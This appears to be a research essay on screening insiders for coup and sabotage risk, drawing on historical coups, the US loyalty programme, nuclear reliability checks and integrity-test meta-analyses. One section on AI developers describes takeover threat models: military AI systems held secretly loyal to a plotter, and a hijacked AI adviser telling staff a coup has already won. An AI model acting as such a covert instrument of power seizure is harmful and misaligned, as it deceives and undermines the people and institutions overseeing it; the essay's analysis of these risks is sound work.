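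Valery Sablin was the political officer of the frigate *Storozhevoy*. On 8 November 1975, while the ship was at Riga for the anniversary of the Revolution, he locked the captain below and persuaded part of the crew to follow him. He planned to sail to Leningrad and broadcast an appeal for a new revolution against leaders he believed had betrayed Lenin's principles. One officer slipped ashore and raised the alarm. Aircraft bombed the ship and damaged its steering, sailors freed the captain, and the captain shot Sablin in the leg. The Soviet authorities executed him in 1976.

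The navy and the Communist Party had judged Sablin on his political beliefs, which were the right thing to judge. He had graduated from the academy that trained political officers, and he knew the doctrine thoroughly and believed it. His belief made him dangerous because he measured the country's leaders against the doctrine and found them corrupt. As a young man he had reportedly written to Khrushchev to complain about inequality and been reprimanded, so his superiors had at least one sign of how seriously he took the doctrine. He would have scored very well on a test of commitment to the state's official beliefs.

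In August 1991, the officials in charge of Soviet security tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov and defence minister Dmitry Yazov joined the vice-president, the prime minister and the interior minister in detaining him at his holiday home and declaring a state of emergency. Gorbachev had appointed both Kryuchkov and Yazov and thought they were loyal to him.

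Gorbachev had plenty of warning. In June the prime minister had asked the Soviet parliament for some of Gorbachev's powers, and Kryuchkov, Yazov and the interior minister had supported the request in a closed session. Days later the US ambassador passed on a warning from the mayor of Moscow that named several of the plotters. Gorbachev dismissed it and sacked none of them. The KGB was listening to his conversations, and in late July it recorded him discussing plans to replace Kryuchkov and Yazov. Because the plotters controlled the surveillance, they learned from it that they had little time left, while Gorbachev learned nothing about them.

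The coup collapsed within three days. The head of the air force did not support it, so The Strategy Bridge overstates the case when it writes that all the high-level officers did. But the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance from the Russian parliament. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's side spread the idea that the plotters were elderly, unsupported and losing their troops, until the plotters doubted that soldiers would obey them and called off the attack on the parliament.

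### Commanders who stayed loyal

The cases of these commanders, like those of the famous spies, can't show how often such judgements fail, because almost nobody outside their own countries remembers the commanders who served their term and retired. Bhutto had been right about Tikka Khan, who served him compliantly for four years, and Allende had been right about Prats.

Albrecht and colleagues count 191 attempts by elite officers over 68 years, or fewer than three a year worldwide. If the world's armed forces had around 600 posts of that seniority at any time, which is only a guess, then roughly one holder in 200 or fewer led an attempt in a typical year. A ruler who trusted all of these officers without question would usually have been right, so neither a good record nor a single disaster is much evidence of how well he judges them.

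Countries also vary enormously around the average. In Democracy Paradox, Singh names three conditions that make coups more likely: a regime somewhere between democracy and consolidated dictatorship, a history of coups, and poverty. Five Pakistanis had commanded the army before Zia, and two of them, Ayub Khan and Yahya Khan, had ruled the country. That record gave Bhutto good reason to worry about anyone he appointed, and to put more effort into limiting what any army chief could do than into comparing candidates' characters.

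Screening may also have stopped some dangerous generals without anyone noticing, or removed the wrong people. According to the blog Brown Pundits (2019), Bhutto's favourite for army chief was General Majeed Malik, a sound professional, until a scandal at a hotel ruled him out and he became an ambassador. If the story is true, a lapse in personal conduct, which reliability programmes do look for, helped clear the way for Zia.

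### Plots uncovered in advance

Albrecht and colleagues count only overt coup attempts, so their data are little help in finding plots stopped early. Individual cases suggest that informers expose more plots than vetting does.

The 1973 plot in Pakistan is the clearest example. Its members were mostly serving officers, angry that nobody had punished Yahya Khan's circle for the loss of East Pakistan, and two of them were sons of generals. A background check would probably have found excellent families and good careers. Lieutenant Colonel Tariq Rafi, whom the plotters hoped to recruit, reported them to the army instead. The captain who gave away Chávez's coup and the officer who escaped from the *Storozhevoy* also raised the alarm, but at a later stage. Saudi Arabia arrested hundreds of officers over an alleged plot in 1969, possibly after a tip from an American intelligence agency.

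Other plotters abandoned their plans. Orbach describes the Cherry Blossom Society, a group of middle-ranking Japanese officers in the early 1930s who planned to kill the country's political leaders with bombers and poison gas. They gave up twice, when senior generals withdrew their support or seemed likely to resist.

Vetting is unlikely to have exposed many of these people. Conspirators have to recruit, and anyone they approach may report them, whereas background checks happen only once every few years and mostly cover the past. Historians can also find informers more easily than they can find officers whom suspicious superiors quietly kept away from troops. Governments sometimes invent or exaggerate plots to justify a purge, so arrests alone don't prove that there was a real plot.

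Watching for plots also produces false alarms. When India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru died in 1964, the intelligence service warned of a possible coup because an artillery brigade had moved to Delhi. According to an opinion piece in Deccan Chronicle, the brigade had come for its annual firing practice. The head of the service nevertheless personally shadowed the army chief throughout the funeral procession.

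### How far the comparison extends to AI developers

An executive at an AI developer could do much of what he needed to seize power under his ordinary authority, as Zia and Kryuchkov could. That makes him more like them than like Ana Montes, who had to hide everything she did for Cuba. Forethought thinks such a person would most plausibly begin by seeking much more moderate power, and lists ideology, fear of catastrophe and self-aggrandisement among the possible motives.

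The comparison is weakest on the need for accomplices, because AI systems might replace them. Forethought cites coups carried out by just 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. But even the smallest coups depended on thousands of other soldiers choosing not to intervene. In Filan, Davidson argues that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only a tenth of a country's military AI systems, provided the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

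AI might also create the impression of inevitable victory that Singh considers decisive. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military staff rely on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The same claim from a captured radio station would be less convincing, and in Turkey in 2016 the president used an aide's phone to respond to the plotters' broadcast.

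Unless armed forces widely deploy AI far more advanced than today's, the head of an AI company commands no troops and has to gain influence over people who do, or secretly build his own force. Most coups have also happened in poor or unstable states, whereas the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so the 76% success rate of elite officers is very weak evidence about an American executive's chances. Davidson regards mature democracies as fairly safe from ordinary military coups, partly because soldiers in a country like the United States strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same.

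He is more worried about executive coups, and his main example is Venezuela. Chávez won the 1998 presidential election six years after his failed coup. Over two decades, he and his successor removed the checks on their power, mostly through new laws, friendly judges and further votes. Vetting could have added nothing to what voters already knew in 1998, because Chávez had taken responsibility for the coup on national television the day it happened.

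## Can a programme screen for beliefs instead?

If tests for drink and debt miss people who act from conviction, a government could screen for beliefs instead. Several governments have done so, but there is very little evidence that their programmes found insiders who were about to do harm. The largest programme, in the United States, checked about five million people.

These programmes tend to confuse beliefs, membership and intentions. A *belief* is something a person thinks, such as that capitalism is unjust. *Membership* means belonging to a party, faith or community where many people share that belief. Governments want to find *intentions* to misuse access, but investigators can usually document only membership and expressed beliefs.

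### The American loyalty programme

In March 1947 President Harry Truman ordered loyalty investigations of everyone entering civilian federal jobs and checks on the two million people already in them. Teaching American History's *Executive Order 9835* (1947) states that the loyalty of "by far the overwhelming majority" of employees was beyond question, but it treats any disloyal employee as a threat to democracy. According to Truman Library's *Truman’s Loyalty Program*, Truman hesitated at first because he feared for employees' civil liberties, but fear of Communism was growing and the Republicans had just won Congress.

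Investigators began by checking names against existing records. If they found something, the FBI looked further and a board in the employee's own agency decided the case. Employees who lost could appeal to the head of the agency and then to a central Loyalty Review Board. The Attorney General kept a list of subversive organisations, and the agency boards had no power to question it. Membership of a listed organisation therefore counted against an employee whether or not the board thought the organisation was dangerous.

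Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reports an early count, in which the Attorney General announced that 2,110,521 employees were loyal beyond question and 6,344 had needed further investigation. Boards had judged 59 people disloyal. Another 44 of the suspects turned out only to share a name with somebody else.

Handler (2026), in *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*, gives the totals for 1948 to 1953, when about five million people passed through government service. Agency boards took up 13,086 cases, roughly one for every 380 people. (The number still undecided below is calculated from the others.)

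| Result at the agency | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agency decided for the employee | 10,116 | 77.3% |
| Employee resigned before a decision | 2,162 | 16.5% |
| Agency decided against the employee | 210 | 1.6% |
| Not yet decided when reported | 598 | 4.6% |

After appeals, the programme found between 200 and 300 people disloyal. Histories usually give much larger figures, 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations, but the Truman Library's version of those figures covers 1947 to 1956. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower replaced the loyalty programme with one concerned mainly with security. According to *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*, he had complained that Truman was complacent about "security risks" such as alcoholics and homosexuals. Many of the 2,700 were therefore probably not dismissed for their politics.

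The resignations are hard to interpret because some who left may have had something to hide, while others may have preferred a new job to a hearing about their private lives.

### Did the loyalty programme find any spies?

The Week's *Removing 'the enemy within'* states that a decade of questionnaires and 25,000 in-depth investigations found no spies. One possible exception is Joseph Petersen, a codebreaker at the National Security Agency who gave documents to the Dutch. U.S. News & World Report's *HUNT FOR REDS IN U.S. EMPLOY*, from the 1950s, credits Eisenhower's recheck of federal workers with exposing him, and reports that he pleaded guilty to misusing classified information and received seven years in prison. Even if the recheck did expose him, his case had nothing to do with Communism, so a perfect test of political belief would have cleared him.

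The programme missed at least one real Soviet agent. Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, was passing FBI material to Soviet intelligence while the government was checking its staff. Decrypted Soviet messages led the FBI to her, and agents arrested her in March 1949. (Appeal courts later overturned her convictions because of how the FBI had gathered its evidence.)

The programme may have found almost no spies because very few were left to find, so its record doesn't prove that the method was useless. Macmillan's *Red Scare*, an extract from a history textbook, explains that most of the well-connected amateur spies had moved on to other careers, and that historians doubt there was much Soviet espionage in the United States after 1947. The programme may also have deterred some people from applying. But if spies were that scarce, the boards were bound to spend nearly all their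 time on innocent people. If there were ten spies among the five million and every one came before a board, more than 99.9% of the people in the hearings would still not have been spies.

The verdicts also depended heavily on who was judging and by what standard. At first, boards could dismiss employees only if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were disloyal. In April 1951 Truman changed the standard to reasonable doubt about their loyalty, which in effect made employees prove their innocence. The Review Board also got a new chairman that year. In Handler's data, the Board ruled against 43% of the people it judged from 1948 to 1950 and 68% from 1951 to 1953. The later cases may have been stronger, but the rule change probably explains much of the difference.

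John Service, a diplomat, was one of the people affected. The State Department cleared him, but the Review Board found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and the department dismissed him in 1951. The Supreme Court overturned the dismissal in 1957 because officials had broken their own procedures. It did not rule on whether he was loyal.

### How a test of loyalty spreads

In December 1948 the programme's Review Board told agencies to ignore an employee's religion, race, marital status and, unless the law required otherwise, political opinions, but some agencies considered opinions anyway. The Truman Library notes that past involvement in protests or strikes could prompt an investigation, and The Week says that socialising with people of another race could too.

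Some of the programme's supporters openly wanted a broader test. One senator warned of "men of leftist thinking" and of officials who were not devoted to private enterprise. Republicans in Congress had spent years in opposition while Democratic presidents built up the civil service, and they had reason to worry that it would resist their policies. A test for spies would not have met that concern, but a test for left-wing views might have. (The same question has come up again with recent loyalty tests in US agencies.)

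Hearings could also demand answers that nobody could honestly give. Time's *An Orwellian Glimpse* describes a board that asked a woman whether she would tell her supervisor if her brother were connected with certain organisations. She replied that she didn't know, because "some things you don't know until they really happen", but added that she would certainly report him if he were going to commit sabotage. The agency dismissed her nearly a year after suspending her. Her first answer was reasonable for a situation she had never faced, and a spy would have known to say yes.

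Most of the people the programme dismissed held relatively junior posts. In the 1950s, a speaker for the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that even a disloyal postman could do some damage by not delivering the mail. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify screening practically anyone. A government worried about grave misuse of access would do better to concentrate on the few posts that make such misuse possible.

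### Fuchs, Hall and Oppenheimer

The most damaging known spies of the period worked on the atomic bomb during the war, before Truman's programme existed. Two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were physicists at Los Alamos who acted from conviction. Decrypted Soviet messages exposed both.

Fuchs had joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933. By most accounts, the British security service had a report of his Communism but discounted it, partly because it came from the Nazi authorities. The British needed physicists, so they cleared him for atomic work in 1941 and later vouched for him to the Americans. By 1949 he was running theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre. He confessed in January 1950, after the decrypted messages pointed to him.

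A strict test of belief or membership would have excluded Fuchs, which is probably the best historical argument for having one. It would have been less reliable against Hall, who was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 and had some left-wing friends but hardly any past for an investigator to examine. That autumn he offered the Soviet Union information about the bomb, and later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on it. He could not have formed that intention before he knew what the laboratory was building.

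Excluding everyone like Fuchs would have deprived the project of many other scientists, because left-wing politics was common among physicists of that generation. If, say, 100 of 1,000 scientists had Communist friends or a Communist past, and the 100 included two of the project's three spies, a ban would have kept out those two spies and 98 other scientists, including the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer.

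Oppenheimer's brother, wife and several friends had been Communists. In 1943 army security officers didn't want to clear him, but the general in charge of the project overruled them because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Eleven years later the Atomic Energy Commission reconsidered his clearance. A three-member panel found that Oppenheimer was loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring it. The commission agreed in June 1954, a day before the clearance would have expired.

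The case against Oppenheimer combined his beliefs, associations, policy advice and conduct. His opponents resented his advice against building the hydrogen bomb, which the government had asked him for. But in 1943 he had also lied to security officers about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and an agency could reasonably hold that against anyone. In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision against him. She cited an unfair process and wrote that later evidence had only reinforced the view that he was loyal. Historians have found no convincing evidence that he spied.

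One government cleared a spy whose Communist past was on file, and another later excluded a man its own officials considered loyal. In both cases, the political climate and the demand for physicists seem to have mattered at least as much as the evidence about the man.

### Recruits in Germany

Since July 2017, Germany's military counterintelligence service has checked every recruit before weapons training. Previously it had checked only people going into sensitive posts. The check draws on police and intelligence records, so it mainly finds people who have already come to the authorities' attention. A very small share of applicants have failed it.

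Nobody can tell how many of those rejections were correct, because the rejected applicants never joined. Someone with ties to a violent group might have stolen weapons, or served four years and drifted away from the group. To measure the error rate, the army would have to admit some of the people it now rejects and see what they did, which it won't do. The check also can't detect soldiers who become extremists later, and the service still investigates hundreds of suspected cases among soldiers each year.

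The best-known German case involved Franco A., an officer who had joined long before 2017. In 2013 he submitted a master's thesis at a French military academy. The academy's head rejected it as extremist, and a German military historian who reviewed it reached a similar view. Franco A. claimed he had written it carelessly and under time pressure. His superiors accepted this and let him write another thesis and continue his career.

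In February 2017 Austrian police detained him at Vienna airport when he came to collect a loaded pistol he had hidden in a toilet. His fingerprints matched those of a supposed Syrian refugee, an identity he had invented. A Frankfurt court convicted him in 2022 of preparing a serious act of violence and sentenced him to five and a half years. He denied planning an attack.

His written beliefs were a real warning, and his superiors had them more than three years before his arrest. They could have kept him away from weapons and watched him more closely without having to prove he intended anything. They had much less reason to treat the thesis as proof of a plot, since other people in the army have presumably expressed such views without acting on them. The pistol and the false identity were far stronger evidence of one, because hardly any innocent officer has both.

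### Pakistan's nuclear staff

Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, the military body that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, runs a personnel reliability programme partly modelled on the American one. Its officials have told visiting journalists and scholars that they examine candidates' families, finances, contacts and religious views, and that they repeat the checks. They say they look for extremism, not ordinary piety.

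The programme exists, but almost everything known about how well it works comes from the people who run it. Outsiders can't check how many candidates it has rejected, whether any of those were dangerous, or how investigators distinguish extremism from devotion.

Pakistan has good reason to worry about insiders' beliefs. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a senior nuclear engineer with well-known and eccentric religious views, left the country's atomic energy commission in 1999 and met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in August 2001. Bunn and Sagan report that active Pakistani military personnel working with al-Qaeda tried at least twice to kill Pervez Musharraf while he was president.

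A test for religious extremism is also hard to keep consistent in a country where most people are devout. Examiners must decide how much devotion is too much, and their answer may depend on who governs. Under General Zia, the army encouraged displays of piety. A screen designed then might well have favoured people whom a later screen would reject.

### Afghan recruits

Afghan soldiers and police killed dozens of the foreign troops training or serving with them in 2012, the worst year for such attacks. Recruits already had to go through vetting, in which village elders vouched for each of them and officials took fingerprints and iris scans and checked what records existed.

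When an elder vouches for a recruit, he gives evidence about the recruit's family and reputation, so this is in effect a check on membership. It may reveal that a family supports the Taliban, but an elder under Taliban pressure can vouch for anyone. It also could not predict a quarrel on a base a year later. US commanders attributed only a minority of the attacks to Taliban infiltration, and thought personal grievances or anger at foreign troops explained many of the others. These were rough estimates, because most of the attackers were dead or had escaped.

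After the attacks, US special forces suspended the training of new local police while they re-vetted existing members, and the Afghan army dismissed or detained hundreds of soldiers. Attacks fell sharply in 2013. Better vetting may have contributed, but the coalition had also posted armed guards to protect its troops when they worked with Afghans. It was also handing over the fighting and withdrawing, which left fewer foreigners within reach. The figures don't show how much each of these changes contributed to the fall.

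Knowing someone for years did not guarantee their loyalty either. Bunn and Sagan describe how Ahmed Wali Karzai, the Afghan president's brother, was killed in 2011 by his principal guard, who had worked with the family for seven years.

### Indira Gandhi's bodyguards

The proposal to move Indira Gandhi's Sikh guards to the outer perimeter would have screened them purely by group membership and kept both of her killers away from her.

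The rule looks so accurate in this case only because we know the outcome. If she had 100 guards, ten of them Sikhs, the rule would have moved ten men, two of whom were plotting to kill her. That is a predictive value of 20%, far better than that of the hypothetical polygraph in the National Research Council's 2003 study. But other Indian officials had Sikh guards who never harmed them. Applied to all officials with Sikh guards, the rule would have moved a great many innocent men for each killer.

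The officials did have more to go on than religion. Some Sikh soldiers had mutinied after the attack on the Golden Temple, although the great majority stayed at their posts. These events made it more likely that a Sikh guard would want to kill Indira Gandhi, but they didn't reveal which one. Many Sikhs must have been furious about the attack without wanting to hurt anyone, so the officials could not have identified the two guards who killed her by asking about their beliefs, even if everyone had answered honestly.

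The harm from a mistake also matters. Moving a guard to the perimeter would have harmed him less than dismissing him, but he would have known exactly why he was moved. If the government had publicly distrusted Sikhs in its own service, it might also have turned some of them against it.

A membership rule also creates blind spots. According to Bunn and Sagan, the officer in charge of Gandhi's security recalled that when he reorganised it after the death threats, he concentrated on attacks from outside. One of the killers, Satwant Singh, was a newly added guard. By most accounts, he and Beant Singh arranged to change their duties so they would be posted near each other that morning. A ban on guards choosing their own shifts or partners would have applied to everyone and might have disrupted the plot without anyone asking about religion.

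No membership rule could have protected Musharraf. The men who tried to kill him were Muslims in a mostly Muslim army, so there was no small group to remove.

### Do American nuclear checks overlook domestic extremists?

In *The Threat from Within* (2023), the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues that US nuclear security pays too little attention to Americans with violent domestic ideologies because it developed to counter foreign enemies and, after 2001, jihadists. In an earlier Stimson paper, *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Nuclear Security Culture* (2022), Nair points out that the rules of the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program don't define extremism. She also cites a Department of Homeland Security review that found no department-wide definition of domestic violent extremism and no list of behaviours for staff to look for.

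The argument rests largely on four people, and their cases support it to very different degrees.

Matthew Gebert is the strongest example. He joined the State Department in 2013 and held a Top Secret clearance with access to especially restricted intelligence. From about 2015 he helped organise white nationalists around Washington, and he said on a podcast, under a false name, that whites needed their own country with nuclear weapons. Federal investigators examined him twice. They renewed his clearance the year after he marched at the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. His brother reported him to the FBI in July 2019. The department suspended him that August, after the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremists, identified him publicly.

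Gebert was a capable official who hid his politics, so he resembles the high-functioning insider more closely than most extremists do. Some of his activities involved the kind of membership that the clearance form asks about. His case shows that the clearance system can miss extreme beliefs and an active role in a movement, which is a serious failure. But there is no public evidence that he misused his access, so the case is not evidence that the system missed a plot.

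Brandon Russell is a weaker example, because nothing suggests that he ever worked at a nuclear site or went through a reliability programme. He founded Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group named after the German for "atomic weapons", and then served in the Florida National Guard. He voiced his views openly there, and the military should have noticed him. In 2017, after one of his roommates killed the other two, police found explosives and small amounts of radioactive material in Russell's garage. The killer told police that Russell had planned to attack a nuclear power plant. A court later convicted Russell of conspiring to attack Baltimore's electricity supply.

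Ashli Babbitt, whom a police officer shot dead during the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, had been a guard at a nuclear plant in Maryland from 2015 to 2017. The Stimson Center argues that her social media posts should have worried her employer, but most of the posts it quotes date from 2018 or later, after she had left. While she worked at the plant, another woman accused Babbitt of ramming her car and obtained protective orders against her. A court acquitted Babbitt of the criminal charges, but existing reliability criteria already cover accusations of violence, so the plant didn't need a test of political belief to look into this one.

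Her posts would have been poor evidence anyway. If 10% of a plant's staff repeated political conspiracy theories online, and half of the people who might sabotage it did so, such a post would raise the chance that an employee was a potential saboteur from 1 in 1,000 to only 1 in 200.

The fourth case partly contradicts Nair, who has "little to no doubt" that someone who voiced jihadist views at work as freely as Russell voiced his would have been investigated. Sharif Mobley, a labourer who worked at several American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslims infidels and warned fellow union members to look out when the holy war came. He passed repeated background checks, and his colleagues apparently reported nothing. Nidal Hasan was just as open in the army. The failure to act on open statements therefore seems to extend beyond white Americans, though it may well be worse in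 their case.

Mobley moved to Yemen in 2008. The authorities there detained him in 2010 and later charged him with killing a hospital guard. Neither Yemen nor the United States has charged him with terrorism. Some writers have speculated that he meant to attack an American plant, but nobody has established that he had such a plan.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech, religion and association, and the Fourth limits searches and surveillance. The Stimson Center concedes that these rights partly explain why screening has focused on foreign influence, which officials can investigate with fewer constitutional problems. It asks for clearer guidance on reading employees' social media within those limits.

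The courts were slow to restrain the loyalty programme. In 1950 a federal appeals court held in *Bailey v. Richardson* that the programme was lawful and that an employee had no constitutional right to a hearing before losing her job. The Supreme Court split evenly on the case, which left that ruling in place. It ruled for several dismissed employees in the 1950s, but Handler explains that it did so mostly on the narrow ground that agencies had not followed their own rules.

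The Supreme Court went further in two 1967 rulings. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* it held that New York could not dismiss university staff for belonging to the Communist Party unless they specifically intended to further the party's unlawful aims. In *United States v. Robel*, later that year, it struck down a law that barred party members, active or passive, from working in defence plants, whether or not their jobs were sensitive. The Court accepted that Congress could keep people out of sensitive posts if they would use them to disrupt production, but wanted a narrower law. Both rulings separate membership from intention, as a good screen would, but they leave the government to prove intention, which is harder than proving membership.

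An agency has more freedom in deciding who sees secrets than in deciding who may work for the state at all, because nobody has a right to a security clearance and judges rarely second-guess an agency's reasons for refusing one. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a private company may refuse to hire someone over political views unless another law forbids it. Some states, including California, protect employees' political activity.

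The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in 1995, when it ruled that Germany had violated the rights of Dorothea Vogt, a language teacher it had dismissed for her work in the Communist Party. The judges noted that her post involved no security risk and that nobody had accused her of indoctrinating pupils.

### Asking about conduct and commitments

An employer can avoid much of this difficulty by asking what people have done and what they have promised. Nair recommends judging behaviour instead of group or appearance, mainly to reduce bias. Behaviour is also better evidence, because many people share a belief with a saboteur but very few have hidden a weapon, invented an identity or lied about belonging to a violent group.

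Some official rules already work this way. In December 2021 the US Defense Department revised its ban on active participation in extremist activities to cover what service members do online. After Mobley's arrest, the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that plant workers disclose their foreign travel, and that plants train staff to recognise behaviour linked to terrorist plans. A worker who hid a trip would then be breaking a rule, and his employer could act on that without deciding what he believed.

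Commitments are promises about future conduct. German law requires soldiers to recognise the country's free democratic order and to uphold it in everything they do. An employer could ask people in powerful posts whether they have promised obedience to anyone outside the organisation, and have them agree to follow certain rules even when they think a cause justifies breaking them. Sablin, the Soviet political officer, would have passed any test of Communist belief, but seizing his ship would have broken a promise never to take command without authority.

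A determined insider can make such a promise falsely, as Zia did when he swore loyalty with a Quran in his hand. The promise is useful only if someone checks whether he keeps it and has the authority to remove him when he doesn't. Even then, an employer might not learn of his disloyalty until he first breaks the promise, which for someone like Zia would be during the coup.

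## Can personality tests pick out dangerous ambition?

People can make false promises, so an employer might try to judge their character. Psychologists have long measured three traits that sound close to dangerous ambition, and many companies give job applicants honesty tests. These tests predict ordinary misconduct at work, mostly things like theft, absence and rule-breaking, though researchers disagree about how well. But someone preparing to seize power can avoid all of these behaviors.

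### Three dark traits

Psychologists call narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy the "dark triad". Narcissism is an inflated view of oneself, a sense of entitlement and a need for admiration. Machiavellianism is a cynical view of other people, a belief that manipulation works, and a willingness to put expediency above principle. Psychopathy is a lack of concern for other people and rules, along with impulsiveness and little guilt. Clinicians first described narcissism and psychopathy as disorders, but researchers now also treat them as traits that vary among ordinary people.

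Ambition only partly overlaps with these traits, since many people want to run an organisation but would never break its rules to do so. A common narcissism questionnaire includes items about leadership and dominance, so an excellent executive may well score higher than an excellent clerk.

Researchers usually measure the traits by self-report, asking people how far they agree with a list of statements. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) quotes typical ones. Agreeing with "I insist on getting the respect that is due me" indicates narcissism, and agreeing with "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there" indicates Machiavellianism. One psychopathy questionnaire includes "I can remain calm in situations that would make many other people panic", which would be a desirable quality in a reactor operator.

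Trained assessors can instead use the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R). They interview the person, read the person's records and give 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items. A disciplined plotter would probably not score very high. Charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation account for at most 8 of the 40 points, and coldness, lack of remorse and refusal to accept responsibility for another 8. Most of the remaining points are for things like impulsiveness, irresponsibility and juvenile delinquency. Someone who got full marks in only the first two groups would score 16, and researchers usually require 30 to call a person psychopathic.

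Ratings by colleagues avoid relying on a person's own account, but they work badly for Machiavellianism because the better people are at manipulation, the less their colleagues notice it. Self-report questionnaires have a related weakness, since they measure how willing people are to manipulate others, not how good they are at it.

### Do the traits predict misconduct?

O'Boyle's team combined 245 samples, totaling 43,907 people, from studies published between 1951 and 2011. In every study, people reported their own traits. The table gives the correlations between those traits and misconduct and job performance, corrected for measurement error. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

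| Trait | Misconduct at work | Job performance |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | .43 | −.03 |
| Machiavellianism | .25 | −.07 |
| Psychopathy | .07 | −.10 |

The figure for narcissism is quite large for a personality test, but it comes from only nine studies, and their results varied widely. It may also be too high, because when people report both their own traits and their own misconduct, frank people will admit to more of both. O'Boyle and colleagues complain that researchers had almost entirely ignored this problem. Some questionnaires also count arrests and fights as signs of the trait, and a measure of misconduct may count them too.

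The results for people in authority are more relevant to a potential coup. Psychopathy was less closely related to misconduct in jobs with authority, which included police officers, prison guards and managers. Perhaps people who reach such jobs control their impulses better. They may also misbehave in ways that the usual measures don't cover, as when a police officer provokes a suspect as an excuse to use force. O'Boyle's team also cites a study in which Machiavellians who cared about keeping their power were more conscientious than others and committed less of most kinds of misconduct. An employer who looked for ambitious manipulators among staff with bad records would miss them.

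Newer research supports the same conclusion. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* describes a meta-analysis that separated *primary* psychopathy (mainly coldness and manipulation) from *secondary* psychopathy (mainly impulsiveness and hostility). Most of the harm came from the secondary kind, which colleagues are more likely to notice. *Effects of Big Five, HEXACO, and Dark Triad on Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (2023) added ordinary personality traits to the comparison, but it still measured everyday misconduct.

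### The dispute over integrity tests

Employers use integrity tests to identify applicants who are likely to steal or cause trouble. *Overt* tests ask directly about attitudes to dishonesty, and sometimes about past dishonest acts. *Personality-based* tests infer the risk from traits such as dependability.

PERSEREC, the Pentagon centre that keeps the database of American spies, paid for the first comprehensive review of integrity tests. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) analysed 665 correlations, and its results appeared in a journal as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) analysed 104 studies that met stricter conditions and found weaker relationships than the first review had.

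| How the studies measured misconduct | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All methods | .47 | .32 |
| People's own admissions | .58 | .42 |
| Other sources | .32 | .11 (other people's reports), .15 (employee records) |

Both reviews found that the tests predict the misconduct people admit to much better than the misconduct others record. This could be because some people are franker than others, or because most misconduct goes undetected.

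The most useful figure for an employer is the correlation between applicants' test scores and what others later record about them. Ones and colleagues put it at .39 for overt tests and .29 for personality-based tests. For theft alone, the figure for overt tests was only .13. Employers catch few thieves, which weakens any correlation with theft, but the team calculated that correcting for even very poor records would raise the figure only to about .20. The team suspected that the tests measure general conscientiousness. If so, they would be poorly suited to catching a patient plotter, who may be extremely conscientious.

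The gap between the two reviews led to an angry exchange. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, reported that only about 30% of the earlier studies they could obtain met their conditions. Some types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high figures, up to .80 where the outcome was a polygraph result. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, objected that the new review covered only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. The companies that sell the tests also replied in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012), and took the new results as confirmation that the tests work.

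The publishers have a financial interest in that conclusion, and it may affect the research. In Van Iddekinge's data, the correlation between test scores and job performance was .27 in studies by publishers and .12 in studies by others.

Nobody has explained the gap. In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, Sackett and Schmitt (2012) compared the most similar studies in each review and concluded that different inclusion criteria, statistical corrections and chance were all unlikely explanations. They could not go further because neither review team had documented its data fully enough. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that earlier meta-analyses of hiring tools had often corrected wrongly for the fact that employers see only the people they hire. All the older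 figures are therefore approximate.

### What a correlation means for 1,000 applicants

Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants, hires them all, and later counts the 100 with the worst records as wrongdoers. If the test were useless, about ten of the wrongdoers would be among the 100 applicants with the riskiest scores. The table shows how many would be in that group at some of the correlations above, assuming test scores and misconduct both follow a bell curve.

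| Correlation | Where it comes from | Wrongdoers in the riskiest tenth | Others in the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| .15 | Integrity tests and employee records (Van Iddekinge and colleagues) | 15 | 85 |
| .39 | Overt tests of applicants (Ones and colleagues) | 26 | 74 |
| .43 | Narcissism and misconduct (O'Boyle and colleagues) | 28 | 72 |

A shop with many similar applicants might reasonably use any of these tests. Rejecting the tenth of applicants rated riskiest would remove between 15% and 28% of its future wrongdoers, and the shop could easily replace the honest applicants it turned away. But at least 72% of the wrongdoers would still be hired.

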